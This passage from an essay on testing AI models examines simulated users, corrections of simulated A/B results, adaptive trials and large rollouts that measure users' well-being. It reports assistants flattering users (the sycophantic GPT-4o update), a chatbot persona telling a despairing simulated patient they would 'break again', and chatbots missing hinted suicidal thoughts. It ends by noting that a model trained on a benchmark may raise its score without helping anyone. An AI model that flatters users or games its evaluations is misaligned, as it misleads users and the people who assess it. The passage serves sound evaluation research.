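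Researchers can also correct simulated results using human data. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, tried this on a public archive of experiments by the website Upworthy. The raw simulated answers recovered only 39% of the treatment's effect on people. They closed the gap by using human data to learn how simulated answers relate to real ones. The correction works only if the simulated answer captures everything the treatment does, which is Prentice's fourth criterion, and if the relationship still holds for the new treatment. Both conditions are more plausible for a small change to something already tested than for a new kind of assistant, where a substitute for a trial would be most valuable.

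### What these tools are good for

Simulated users let researchers test assistants without risking harm to real people. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had models advise simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. They argue that testing assistants on real people in such a crisis is neither safe nor practical on a large scale. All four models talked too much and offered solutions before exploring the problem. Developers can try to fix these faults without waiting for a trial.

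Simulations can also uncover failures that simpler tests miss. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three mental health chatbots that had responded properly to 85–92% of direct statements about suicide. All three failed when simulated users only hinted at suicidal thoughts over several messages. Each test took about four hours on one processor. A trial with 200 people per group might never include such a conversation, and its researchers would have to step in if it did.

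In one of Steenstra and colleagues' transcripts, a Character.AI persona told a despairing simulated patient that they were going to "break again". Developers can tell that this reply is unacceptable and correct it without following up real patients. A benchmark for sycophancy might also have stopped OpenAI from releasing its flattering update to GPT-4o.

A terrible reply to a benchmark question or a simulated user is enough reason to change an assistant, but a lack of terrible replies isn't evidence that the assistant helps people. These tests are best used to reject dangerous versions and choose which of the remaining ones to test on people.

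### Making trials faster

Results stay useful for longer if researchers test a feature that later models will also have, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. If researchers tested candid disagreement in assistants built on two companies' models and found a similar benefit in both, they would have some reason to expect it in a third. A benchmark could use transcripts to check whether the third model disagrees with users as often. The benefit might still differ, for example if the new model is more tactful.

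Adaptive designs let researchers change a trial while it is running, according to rules they set beforehand. They might start with four versions of an assistant, drop the worst two halfway through, and assign everyone who joins later to the other two or the sham. They could also add a new model when it comes out and compare its users with people assigned to the sham from then on, instead of starting a new trial. The analysis has to account for checking the results more than once. If researchers test five times at the usual 5% level and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%.

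This saves less time for assistants than for drugs. A hospital may take two years to recruit 400 patients, so the first results arrive before most patients have enrolled. An app might recruit 400 people in a day, long before anyone had an eight-week result. Researchers would have to recruit in batches, which takes longer but exposes fewer people to a bad version.

Companies could learn more from their A/B tests by extending them to eight weeks and then sending both groups the same short well-being or symptom questionnaire. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a company would need 16 ÷ 0.05² = 6,400 answers per group. If one person in five replied, it would have to ask 32,000 people in each group, which is feasible for a product with millions of users.

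Such a rollout needs users' consent. A low response rate would bring back all the problems of missing data, so the company should also pay a smaller random sample of users and try hard to reach everyone in it. The rollout would still compare the new version only with the old one, not with having no assistant.

Each rollout would also add a point to the plot of benchmark scores against benefit to users. With 6,400 answers per group, the standard error on the PHQ-9 is about 0.09 points, compared with 0.5 in the invented trial, so chance would account for much less of the scatter. After a few dozen updates, a company could see whether gains on a benchmark had predicted gains for its users. The company would have to keep checking, because a model trained to score well on the benchmark may learn to raise its score without helping anyone.
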